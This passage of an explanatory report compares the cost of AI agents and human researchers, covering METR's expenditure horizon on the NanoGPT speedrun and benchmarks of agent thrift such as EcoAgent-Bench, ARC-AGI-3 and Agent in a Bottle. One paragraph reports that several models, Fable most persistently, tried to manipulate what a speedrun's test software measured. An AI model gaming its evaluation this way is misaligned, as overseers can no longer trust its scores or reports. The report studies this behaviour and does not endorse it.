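These waiting times are based on the assumption that agents' work gets cheaper as fast as answers to test questions do. The benchmarks that Roodman and Bye used cover mathematics, science and games, not long tasks with tools. For SWE-bench Verified, the closest benchmark to METR's work, Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points in their main analysis. Their 90% confidence interval for the yearly change in price runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

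Epoch AI also gives reasons the fall might slow. A model may need a certain minimum size to work well as an agent, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle. These small models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may be faster than the fall for real work. Even if the fall continues, a buyer whose main expense is checking the agent's work would save little.

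## METR's expenditure horizon: agents and humans on the same budget

Ord and his critic had to work out agents' costs from experiments that METR had designed for another purpose. METR already had a benchmark, RE-Bench (2024), that compared agents with people on equal budgets across seven machine learning research tasks. Agents scored higher than human experts when both had little time, but the experts scored higher when both had a lot, so an evaluator's conclusion about which were the better researchers would have depended on the time limit.

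The researchers could split a larger time budget into several independent attempts and keep the best one, instead of running one long attempt. Agents did much better relative to humans this way, according to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the results, but they still fell short of the top experts.

RE-Bench also plotted scores against money, but it left out the cost of the computers that ran the experiments and did not rate agents by the budget at which humans overtook them. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that includes this cost and rates agents by that budget.

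### Where the curves cross

Let s_A(x) and s_H(x) be the improvements that an agent and a human achieve by spending x dollars. The expenditure horizon is

sup{x : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

where sup, short for supremum, means the upper end of the range of budgets at which the agent does at least as well as the human. If the agent leads at first and the curves cross once, the horizon is the crossing point. They can also cross several times. An agent that finds nothing with its first $200 is behind the human at $100, but it may be ahead at $1,000 and behind again at $5,000. The formula takes the last crossing.

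The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the horizon as the budget at which the better deal changes from the agent to the human. This is right for a buyer who must spend the whole budget on one or the other. A buyer who can use both should usually switch to the human well before the horizon, because the last dollars spent on the agent achieve much less than the first.

The cost saving is METR's term for the benefit of switching from the agent to the human at the best moment. If s_A(x) is the score the agent reaches after spending x, and c_H(s) is what a human needs to spend to reach score s, the cost saving is the maximum over x of c_H(s_A(x)) − x. At that point, another dollar raises the score by the same amount whether it is spent on the human or the agent. METR considers the cost saving closer than the horizon to an agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain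 and estimate.

### Why a second run finds less

If an agent with $1,000 beats a human with $1,000, it seems that running it twice should double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may not. They compare an optimisation problem to a tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach the whole tree, while the agent can only reach the share λ that hangs low enough. People find the remaining apples at a rate r_H per dollar, and the agent finds those within its reach at a rate r_A. After spending x_H on people and x_A on the agent,

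apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones.

In a hypothetical example, the agent can reach 30% of the apples. Per $1,000, r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1, so the agent is ten times as fast as the human on the apples it can reach.

| Amount spent | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the human alone |
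| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,350 | 22% | 13% |
| $3,430 | 29% | 29% |
| $6,860 | 30% | 50% |

The expenditure horizon is $3,430. Spending a second $3,430 on the agent adds less than one percentage point, while spending it on the human adds about 21 points.

The best plan is to switch to the human after spending $1,350 on the agent. A human would have needed about $2,510 to pick the same 22%, so the saving is $1,160, a third of the horizon. The saving would be closer to the horizon if the agent found all its apples almost immediately.

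The horizon also depends on who has already worked on the problem. Once the agent has spent $3,430, so few low apples remain that a human finds new apples faster than the agent does from the first dollar. A second run by the same agent would therefore have a horizon of zero. Earlier human work has no such effect in the model, because it removes the same proportion of low and high apples.

That last assumption is doubtful, since people presumably take easy improvements first when they notice them. If so, an agent would also have a shorter horizon on a problem that people had already worked on for years. The model leaves out other things, such as discoveries that make further discoveries possible, and METR says nobody needs to take it literally. But it gives a plausible reason why agents would lead on small budgets and fall behind on large ones.

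### What a 1% improvement costs a human

To measure a horizon, METR needed a problem on which people had made steady, well-documented progress. It chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed level of accuracy in predicting web text, using eight H100 processors, but can change almost anything about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 90 seconds.

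In an earlier study of the first 77 records, METR found four that credited an AI agent alongside a human. One of these agents, Station, noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four contributions deep, but many recent human records were no deeper.

METR interviewed two contributors who held 25 of the 82 records, and they estimated that six of these had taken them 142 hours in total. Together the six improved the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code changes and discussions. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but were more than a third too low on the six records from the interviews. After correcting for this, METR arrived at 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500. The model's estimates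 add little independent support, because METR used the interviews to correct them.

Individual records varied widely around the average. One took five hours and brought a 1.3% improvement, while another took 16 hours and brought 0.3%. At $150 an hour, that is about $580 per 1% for the first and $8,000 for the second. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

METR may also have underestimated the human cost. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation over the year, spread over 18 records. If every record needed that much background time, the six records would have taken about 309 hours, and the cost would rise to about $4,700 per 1%. METR also left out what the contributors spent on processors, but each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, and including it would raise the human cost by less than a tenth.

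### Six runs of up to $10,000

METR ran six models as autonomous agents, once each. The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds to train. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including tokens and processor time. The agents had continuous access to four H100 nodes, 32 processors in all, and could run many experiments at once. Agents often stop before trying very hard, so the harness pushed them to continue.

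Experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If METR had counted only tokens, a $10,000 run would have appeared to cost $1,000 to $3,000. Suppose an agent spends $3,000, three-quarters of it on experiments, on an improvement that would cost $3,250 in human labour. The agent saves $250, but counting only the $750 spent on tokens would put the saving at $2,500.

Experiments can cost much more than this. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two agents that worked for two weeks on another version of the competition, in which contestants try to reduce the number of training steps. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. Together, the two agents used about 14,000 processor hours, which would cost $28,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. At METR's rate, people would charge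 about $5,000 for a 2% improvement, though the rate may not apply to this version. Prime Intellect used processors that would otherwise have been idle, so its real cost may have been small, but a buyer who had to rent them would get a poor deal.

### Real gains and lucky timings

Training times vary slightly from run to run, which makes an agent's best result look better than it is. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.2%, the fastest of the 100 runs will seem about 0.5% faster on average, which matters when 1% of the training time is less than a second.

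After the runs, METR therefore retested, at least 40 times each, every solution that appeared to set a new best and the three best solutions from each $500 of spending. Averaging 40 measurements reduces random variation about sixfold. In the example, the standard deviation would fall from 0.2% to 0.03%, so a lucky timing would be unlikely to be mistaken for a real gain.

Differences between machines can also hide a gain or be mistaken for one. One contributor's computer took 86.74 seconds to run a program with an official time of 86.10 seconds. This 0.7% difference is nearly as large as some of the agents' improvements. The competition therefore compares each new program with the previous record on the same machine.

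The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The two newest models had made real improvements.

| Model | Confirmed improvement | Expenditure horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | none | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models had smaller horizons, the lower of them $600.

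At METR's rate, Opus 4.8's total improvement was worth about $3,750 in human labour, so a buyer who let it spend the full $10,000 would have paid far too much. Its horizon of $3,300 corresponds to 22 hours of human work, less than three working days. Cunningham and Shetty had expected more in their April 2026 article, where they loosely estimate in one place that agents could match about a week of professional work on such problems, and in another about a month.

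METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer whether the improvements from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were good enough to merge. Of the ten main changes, the maintainer would accept seven, but considered four of these too specific to help much with other models. The maintainer would reject one because it had no effect and two because they were brittle. One of the brittle changes switched off part of the training once the model was almost at the target, which has little use outside this competition.

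The maintainer would accept changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving improvements of about 0.9% and 0.5%. If only these changes are counted, the horizons could be at most about $2,250 and $1,250. METR's published horizons include the rejected changes, so they are too high for a buyer who wants code that others will accept.

### How firm the numbers are

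METR recalculated the two horizons with a lower and a higher estimate of what people cost.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are as cheap as in the first row, agents are worth using only for very small budgets, and GPT-5.5 does better than Opus 4.8. METR argues that the size of the improvement at the crossing point should be more stable than the horizon in dollars. This holds for the two higher estimates, where Opus 4.8 reaches about 1.3% and 1.4%, but at $1,000 per 1% the crossing comes at only 0.12%. The $3,300 figure is therefore a rough guess that could be wrong by a factor of four or more in either direction.

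METR blames some of the agents' high costs on its own harness, which gave them so many processors that they probably ran wasteful experiments. It does not expect a better harness to change the horizons much, and its table supports this. If all of Opus 4.8's costs fell by three-quarters, its horizon against a human who charges $2,500 would be a quarter of its current horizon against a human who charges $10,000. That is $14,400 / 4 = $3,600, only slightly more than the current $3,300. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's horizon would rise from $2,300 to $2,350.

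A 75% discount hardly moves the expenditure horizon, which is partly a weakness of the metric. A buyer would care a great deal about the discount, and the cost saving would reflect it. The horizon barely changes because the agents soon run out of improvements they can find, so it mostly measures how much they find before they get stuck. A harness that helped them find better ideas could lengthen it considerably.

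Each model also had only one run, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between models was luck. An agent that happens to try a good idea on the first day can look much better than an equally capable one that never does. Repeating the measurements removes lucky timings, but it doesn't remove the luck in which ideas an agent tries.

The agents may also have known some of the answers. In earlier runs that METR started from record 12, Opus 4.7 said it would use known speedrun improvements and then named one from a later record. METR discarded those runs. When it asked the models about records after number 78, none of them knew any. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train their models on this competition, which could have made the agents look unusually good at it.

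Even a perfect measurement would describe only one small problem. The speedrun trains a model with 124 million parameters, far smaller than any leading model, and contestants can test an idea in under two minutes. Feedback is slower in most large training projects, so agents might do worse on them. But people had already been improving the NanoGPT program for almost two years, and at least one agent had contributed to it before record 78. Agents might do better on an ordinary company's code, which few people have tried to speed up.

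### Newer models and human–agent teams

The strongest models in METR's study are no longer the best available. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 later runs with 18 models on the version of the competition that counts training steps. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap each model's best run closed.

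| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

After a day, Fable 5 had closed two and a half times as much of the gap as Opus 4.8. It was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 at that point, and much of its final lead may be due to its longer run. Prime Intellect didn't give the agents internet access, so they couldn't look up the human solutions. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method.

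These results suggest that Fable 5 would have a longer expenditure horizon than the models METR tested, but they don't show how long it would be. Prime Intellect did not estimate what it cost people to get from 3,290 steps to 2,600. Its table also shows the best of several runs for most models, and a buyer would have to pay for the others too.

*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports results from a similar competition, to train an image classifier quickly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not improve on the existing record, which came from the AI company Hiverge. Fable improved on it by 22%, according to the test software. All three models tried to manipulate what the software measured, and Fable was the most persistent. If Hiverge's own AI system set the earlier record, the result fits the apple-picking model well, because one agent had already found the easier improvements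 and only a more capable agent could find more.

METR's study leaves out teams of humans and agents, though people often use agents as assistants. A team should do at least as well as a human or an agent alone if the human knows when to use the agent. METR points out that this doesn't always happen, since an earlier study found that AI assistance could make people perform worse.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a first experiment with teams. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The 1.8 compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either of them helps compared with working alone. It also counts only hours of human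 work, and Fable 5's advantage could be smaller in dollars if its users spent more on tokens and experiments.

### When agents lead at every budget

An agent has an expenditure horizon only if people eventually overtake it. In the apple-picking example, an agent that could reach 90% of the apples instead of 30% would have a horizon of about $23,000. At 99%, the horizon would be about $46,000. An agent that could reach all of them would have no finite horizon, because it also picks faster and would stay ahead at every budget.

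Evaluators would have trouble measuring the horizon long before that. If they stop each run at $10,000 and the agent is still ahead of people, they can only report that its horizon is above $10,000. To find the budget at which people catch up, they would have to pay for larger runs and estimate what people would achieve with the same money.

METR suggests that once people no longer overtake agents, agents could be measured as METR now measures people, by the cost of each 1% improvement. An agent that needed $500 for an improvement that costs people $2,500 would do the work for a fifth of the price. METR notes that if agents led at every budget in all areas of leading AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

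Owen (2026) answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. This is compatible with the rapid progress that Kinniment and colleagues report, because human scores on research benchmarks often come from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours, whereas METR estimates that people put about 1,650 hours into the NanoGPT speedrun. An agent may beat an expert who has a week and still add little to a program that dozens of people have spent two years improving.

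## EcoAgent-Bench, ARC-AGI-3 and Agent in a Bottle: tasks that score thrift

METR pushed its agents to keep working on the NanoGPT speedrun, so its experiment measured what they achieved with their money but didn't test whether they would save it when appropriate. Three benchmarks from 2026 come closer to testing thrift because each builds a scarce resource into the task. In EcoAgent-Bench, agents buy information from a fixed budget. In ARC-AGI-3, they play unfamiliar games and score lower the more moves they need. In Agent in a Bottle, they have to process millions of items but have only enough tokens to look closely at a few thousand.

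### Paying for information in EcoAgent-Bench

Researchers at the software company Atlassian built the 304 tasks of *EcoAgent-Bench* from existing sets of questions. Every task has a budget and a list of prices in abstract units. A keyword search of the local documents costs 18 units, reading a document costs 22, and a broader web search costs 70. A deep-research tool that searches repeatedly on its own costs 260, and asking a human costs 520.

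The tasks come in five families, which call for different decisions.

| Family | Tasks | Right decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation | 115 | Pay for deep research, because cheaper searches can't find the answer |
| Model upgrade | 100 | Pay for a stronger model on half the tasks and use a cheap one on the rest |
| Cheap questions | 72 | Answer from an ordinary search |
| Stop loss | 10 | Look at the evidence, then decline to answer, because the question has a false premise |
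| Frozen information | 7 | Choose between a cheap and a strong model, with all the evidence at hand |

One escalation task, with a budget of 480 units, asks which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. The local documents don't contain the answer, Marvel, but deep research finds it. The researchers ran two scripted policies on the task. Both have the answer key, so they test only whether a way of choosing tools can succeed within the budget. The script that always uses cheap tools spent 82 units and gave up, while the one that always uses deep research spent 322 and succeeded.

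One of the low-budget questions asks who introduced a 14th-century system of notation, and its budget is 90 units. The answer, John Kukuzelis, is in a local document. The lower-spending script again used 82 units, and this time succeeded. The other script also found the right name but failed because it used 364 units, about four times the budget.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted the Marvel question without an answer key. It searched the local documents and then the web, used 228 units, and gave up. It had 252 units left, too few for deep research, which takes 260. To keep deep research available on this task, an agent can use at most 220 units on smaller searches first. Searching only the local documents would have stayed well within that limit, but GPT-5.4 exceeded it by eight units.

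The Kukuzelis question is an easier test of judgement than it seems, because the budget is 90 units and deep research takes 260. An agent can rule out deep research by comparing the two numbers, without considering whether the evidence is good enough. The decision is interesting only if the agent has enough budget for deep research and has to notice that it doesn't need it.

### Changing the budget

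The researchers therefore tested GPT-5.4 with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units on the 115 escalation tasks, where a successful run costs about 322. A sensible agent would never buy deep research with 202 units, and would usually buy it with 370 once it saw that the cheap evidence was insufficient. GPT-5.4 bought it on none of the tasks with 202 units, on one with 370 and on three with 644. It used no tools in 64% to 79% of the runs.

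On the 72 cheap questions, the researchers tested three models with budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units. The table shows their average spending.

| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when they had a larger budget, although the questions were the same and an ordinary search could answer them. Gemini used deep research on 1.4% of the questions at the two lower budgets, which didn't cover the tool's price, and on 19.4% at 480 units, which did.

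The main comparison covers seven agents and four scripted controls with access to the answers. Overall success can make a policy that always spends heavily look better than it is, so the researchers also split the tasks into 222 from families in which paying more is sometimes right and 82 that are cheap questions or stop-loss tasks. The last column shows the lower of an agent's success rates on the two groups.

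| Agent or control | Success on all tasks | Success in the worse group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 65.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 56.9% | 44.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 53.9% | 46.4% |
| Sonnet with priced tools | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with priced tools | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with priced tools | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Control: always escalate | 76.3% | 12.2% |
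| Control: always escalate, with retries | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Control: budget-aware | 42.4% | 22.0% |
| Control: always cheap | 26.6% | 23.9% |

The scores of the four agents in Claude Code and Codex measure only how often they got the task right, because the researchers didn't record which priced actions they chose. These agents seem far thriftier than the three with priced tools, but the scores can't confirm it. Only the bottom three agents had to stay within the budgets, and they did badly for different reasons. At a budget of 90 units, Sonnet overspent on 74% of the cheap questions and Gemini on 99%. GPT-5.4 spent the least of the three but was usually wrong, so it had the highest cost per success. Average spending divided by success rate was about 2,490 units for GPT-5.4, 1,540 for Gemini and 860 for Sonnet.

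Agents can score higher than the controls, since even the budget-aware script, which has the answers and never overspends, solved fewer than half the tasks. The scripts show that no simple rule works everywhere, as the researchers wanted to establish. The scoring also has a gap. The scripts that always escalate passed all 222 tasks in the first group, including 53 that a cheap model could have solved, so an agent can waste units on those 53 tasks and still get full credit.

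### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of how well AI systems learn new skills, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

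The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines intelligence as efficiency and lists several resources that a player could save, including time, computation and exposure to risk. It then reduces them all to the number of actions. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so an agent can think for an hour before each move without lowering its score. Experiments with the controls do count, so they help the score only if the agent learns something that saves moves later.

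ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. Suppose a typical person needs 20 actions. An agent that explores for eight moves and then finishes in 12 scores (20/20)² = 100%. An agent that explores for 28 moves before finishing in the same 12 scores (20/40)² = 25%. The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks that half credit for twice the human number of actions would be too generous.

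A level can earn at most 115%, so that one lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the result. The formula in the technical report applies this limit before squaring, which would allow 132%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games, gives the official scorer's version, which applies the limit after squaring. Under that version, an agent reaches the maximum once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

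The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a six-level game, an agent might match the human baseline on the first three levels, take twice as many actions on the fourth and four times as many on the fifth, and never finish the sixth. Its weighted total would be 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.0625 = 7.3 out of 21, or 35%. A test that counted only completed levels would give it five out of six, or 83%. A further rule caps the game score at the weighted share of completed levels, here 15/21 or 71%, so an agent can't make up for missing levels by being very efficient on the others.

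The human baselines come from members of the public who had never seen the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, typically ten or slightly more per game. At first the baseline was the second-best player's performance on each level. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median, because one person's early lucky choice could set a standard that later players could not match.

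The median covers only people who finished the level, and if their number is even, the Foundation takes the slower of the two middle results. In the public game bp35, two of 14 players finished all nine levels, so the baseline for the last level is the slower of their two results. "Human efficiency" therefore refers only to people who succeeded. On hard levels they are a small and probably talented group, though the rule isn't very demanding within that group.

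### From under 1% to 100%

The scores rose from near zero to the maximum in eight months. The table combines the launch scores in the technical report with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
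| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The launch scores mostly reflect games that the models couldn't play, not games they played wastefully. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that finished just before this cut-off would score (1/5)² = 4% on the level. Opus 4.6's total of 0.5% therefore means it finished at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted by their position in the game. The Foundation considers the cut-off's effect negligible because a slower solution would earn less than 4% on that level. But a stopped agent also loses the chance to earn points on later levels, which count for more.

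Scores did not improve at first. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A much simpler system, StochasticGoose, had done better on a smaller preview of the benchmark in 2025. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that this small neural network, which learned by trial and error, scored 12.58%.

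Part of the later rise came from the harness. The Foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol also kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. In the game cd82, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with these settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Foundation's co-founder, François Chollet, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for this benchmark.

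The Foundation now reports both kinds of result. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model at its highest reasoning effort scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. In the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people did but cost about 20 times as much. Its best run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the set, or about $342 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it. ARC-AGI-3's score doesn't include cost, though the Foundation publishes the cost beside it.

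In the second harness, the cost of a full Astra run rose with each reduction in reasoning effort, from $17,332 at the highest setting to $23,457 with reasoning switched off. An agent that thinks less before each move presumably makes more moves, and each one requires another call to the model. In a task where actions are limited, a low token budget per step can therefore raise the total cost.

The Foundation runs a competition in which computation is also scarce. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the conditions as one GPU, nine hours and no internet connection, which rules out calls to a large commercial model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. This is a strong result for so little hardware, but competitors can design their systems specifically for these games, so it is weak evidence of what a general-purpose agent could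 do under the same limits.

### Millions of items and five million tokens

A company that wants to classify millions of products could ask a strong model about each of them, at a cost of thousands of dollars. Or it could have the model build something cheap that does the job well enough. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tested whether agents can do this on their own, which they call bottling. Their benchmark consists of three jobs:

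- Find the value of an attribute, such as the material, in product listings (4.77 million cases).
- Judge how well a product matches a shopper's search (2.62 million cases).
- Estimate whether a language model wrote a document (5.62 million cases).

The agent receives all the items at once, without the right answers. It has one A100 graphics processor, ten hours and five million tokens, where an output token counts double and a recently processed input token counts a tenth. The allowance pays for the agent's own reasoning as well as for any calls it makes to label items. It can call only its own model, and it can check its remaining time and tokens whenever it likes. (METR's definition of a resource-limited task fits awkwardly here, because it compares the scarce resource with the default token limit, and in this benchmark the token limit is the scarce resource.)

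The budget allows less than two tokens per shopping search. Sonthalia and colleagues also ran a fixed script that had the cheap model GLM 5.3 Flash label items until the tokens ran out. The model labeled 9,412 shopping searches at about 530 tokens each. At that rate, labeling all 2.62 million would take 1.4 billion tokens, almost 280 times the budget.

An agent therefore has to label a small sample and generalise from it, for example by training a small model on the graphics processor or by writing rules. Labelling more examples improves the training data but leaves fewer tokens for detecting and fixing a failed training run. An agent with four million tokens left can try a second approach, but one with 200,000 left should probably save whatever predictions it has.

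Among the best results, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight) of 0.499 on the shopping searches for $26.28. Calling the same model once for each item would score 0.609 and cost an estimated $17,273. On the product attributes, Opus 5 reached 95% of its one-call-per-item score for $31.40 instead of $27,914.

Ten models attempted each job twice, and 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved with one call per item. In 31 runs, the agent did worse than the better of two small models that the fixed script had trained on its labels. Those labels cost less than $2 per job at GLM 5.3 Flash's prices.

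The next table shows scores for four of the models. Each score is the share of the distance between an uninformative answer and a perfect one that the model covered, averaged over the three jobs.

| Model | One call per item | Bottled | Average cost of a bottling run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 61% | 42% | $29.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 39% | $6.39 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 54% | 39% | $0.81 |
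| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47% | 5% | $0.22 |

The same token budget cost very different amounts depending on the model. GLM 5.3 Flash came within three or four points of Opus 5 at a thirty-sixth of the price. However, these costs appear to cover only tokens. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, ten hours on the graphics processor would add $15, a small part of the total for Opus 5 but nearly all of it for GLM 5.3 Flash.

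### How the bottling runs failed

The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and in eight of these the agent had not delivered the required answer file. GPT-5.6 Sol made four of those eight runs.

Averages can hide such failures. Opus 5's mean score on detecting AI-written documents was 0.713, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One of its two runs scored 0.925, so the other must have scored about 0.5, which is also the score for delivering nothing. A company that hired this agent would get either very good predictions or none, rather than consistently mediocre ones.

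Other agents gave up with almost the whole budget left. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the file of shopping searches with a tool that displayed the first 49 lines and a warning that there were more. The agent concluded that the job had only 49 items, answered those, and declared the job finished with 4.95 million tokens unspent, which made this one of the thriftiest runs in the study by spending alone.

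Bad technical choices also lowered scores. In both of its runs on product attributes, Sonnet 5 used a small off-the-shelf model without training it for the task. The runs scored 0.194 and 0.113, while calling Sonnet 5 once per item scored 0.444. One run used 4.68 million tokens and the other only one million, so a lack of tokens doesn't explain the worse result.

### Whether the scores measure thrift

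A low score on any of these benchmarks could mean that an agent wastes resources or that it can't do the task. If thrift is a separate skill, ranking agents by these scores should produce a different order from ranking them by success alone.

On ARC-AGI-3, understanding a game and playing it efficiently seem to be nearly the same thing. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation expected that AI systems would learn to finish the games but would need many more actions than people. It now describes a "more binary-like pattern", in which a leading model that has understood a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a human. The score therefore mainly measures how many games the agent understands.

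Results on the 25 public games support the same conclusion, although the Foundation warns that developers can tailor their systems to these games. *Memento 3* (2026) compares six systems, which completed between 64 and 183 of the 183 levels. The two that completed every level scored 100.0 and 99.0, so efficiency made little difference between them.

The maximum of 115% per level also hides differences in thrift among the best agents. An agent that uses half as many actions as a human scores no higher than one that uses 7% fewer. In *Tycho* (2026), one run used 14.5% fewer actions than another that completed the same levels, but the official score reflected only part of the saving. *VISTA* reports total actions for this reason. Now that GPT-6.2 scores 100%, the action count would be the more informative number for the leading models.

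GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's earlier set of puzzles without moves or exploration, by 92.5% to 90.4%, but Opus 5 led by 30% to 8% on ARC-AGI-3. This reversal is only weak evidence of a larger role for thrift, because the two benchmarks differ in much more than whether they penalize extra actions. OpenAI's experiment also suggests that GPT-5.6 lost many of its points on ARC-AGI-3 because the harness discarded its reasoning between moves.

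Rankings also change in EcoAgent-Bench. Haiku comes second of the four Claude Code and Codex agents by overall success but last by success in the worse group. Neither measure accounts for what these agents spent, so the change shows only that Haiku's correct answers were less evenly spread across the groups. The three agents that did pay for their tools rank in the same order by overall success, success in the worse group and cost per success. GPT-5.4 never searched in most of its runs on escalation tasks, so its problem also arose before thrift became relevant.

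Strict budgets don't affect a ranking if no agent exceeds them. *AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) sets limits on processors, memory, time and network use for 16 tasks, records what each agent consumes, and lowers its success rate in proportion to any overrun in time, cost or memory. In all five cases it reports, the agent stayed within its limits, so the adjusted success rate equals the unadjusted rate. The success rates are also very uncertain, because there were only three runs per task.

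Agent in a Bottle gives the clearest evidence of a skill that ordinary success rates don't measure. With one call per item, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sonnet 5 both score about 0.44 on product attributes. As bottlers, Terra scores 0.405 and Sonnet 5 scores 0.154. Much of this skill is engineering, though. An agent has to choose a method, train a model and check the result, and it could do all of that badly however many tokens it had.

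To separate the two, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit the token limit, telling the agents about the same budget but not stopping them when it ran out. After the new runs replaced the old ones, 47 of the 60 still fell clearly short of one call per item, compared with 48 before, so the limit was not the main obstacle for most agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled on product attributes and rose from 0.5 to 0.8 on AI-written documents, but improved only slightly on shopping searches. Under the researchers' method of combining the three jobs, its overall result would rise from 6% to about 36%, moving it from ninth of the ten models to around the middle. With one call per item, it would reach roughly 58%, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the improvement may be luck, since each job had only two runs, but a change this large on two of the three jobs is hard to explain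 that way.

In one of the original runs on product attributes, a summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentions watching the budget so as not to exceed it. The agent then started a script that called the model for thousands of items, one after another, and the tokens soon ran out.

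## BAGEN and a placebo-controlled experiment: whether agents can manage a budget they know
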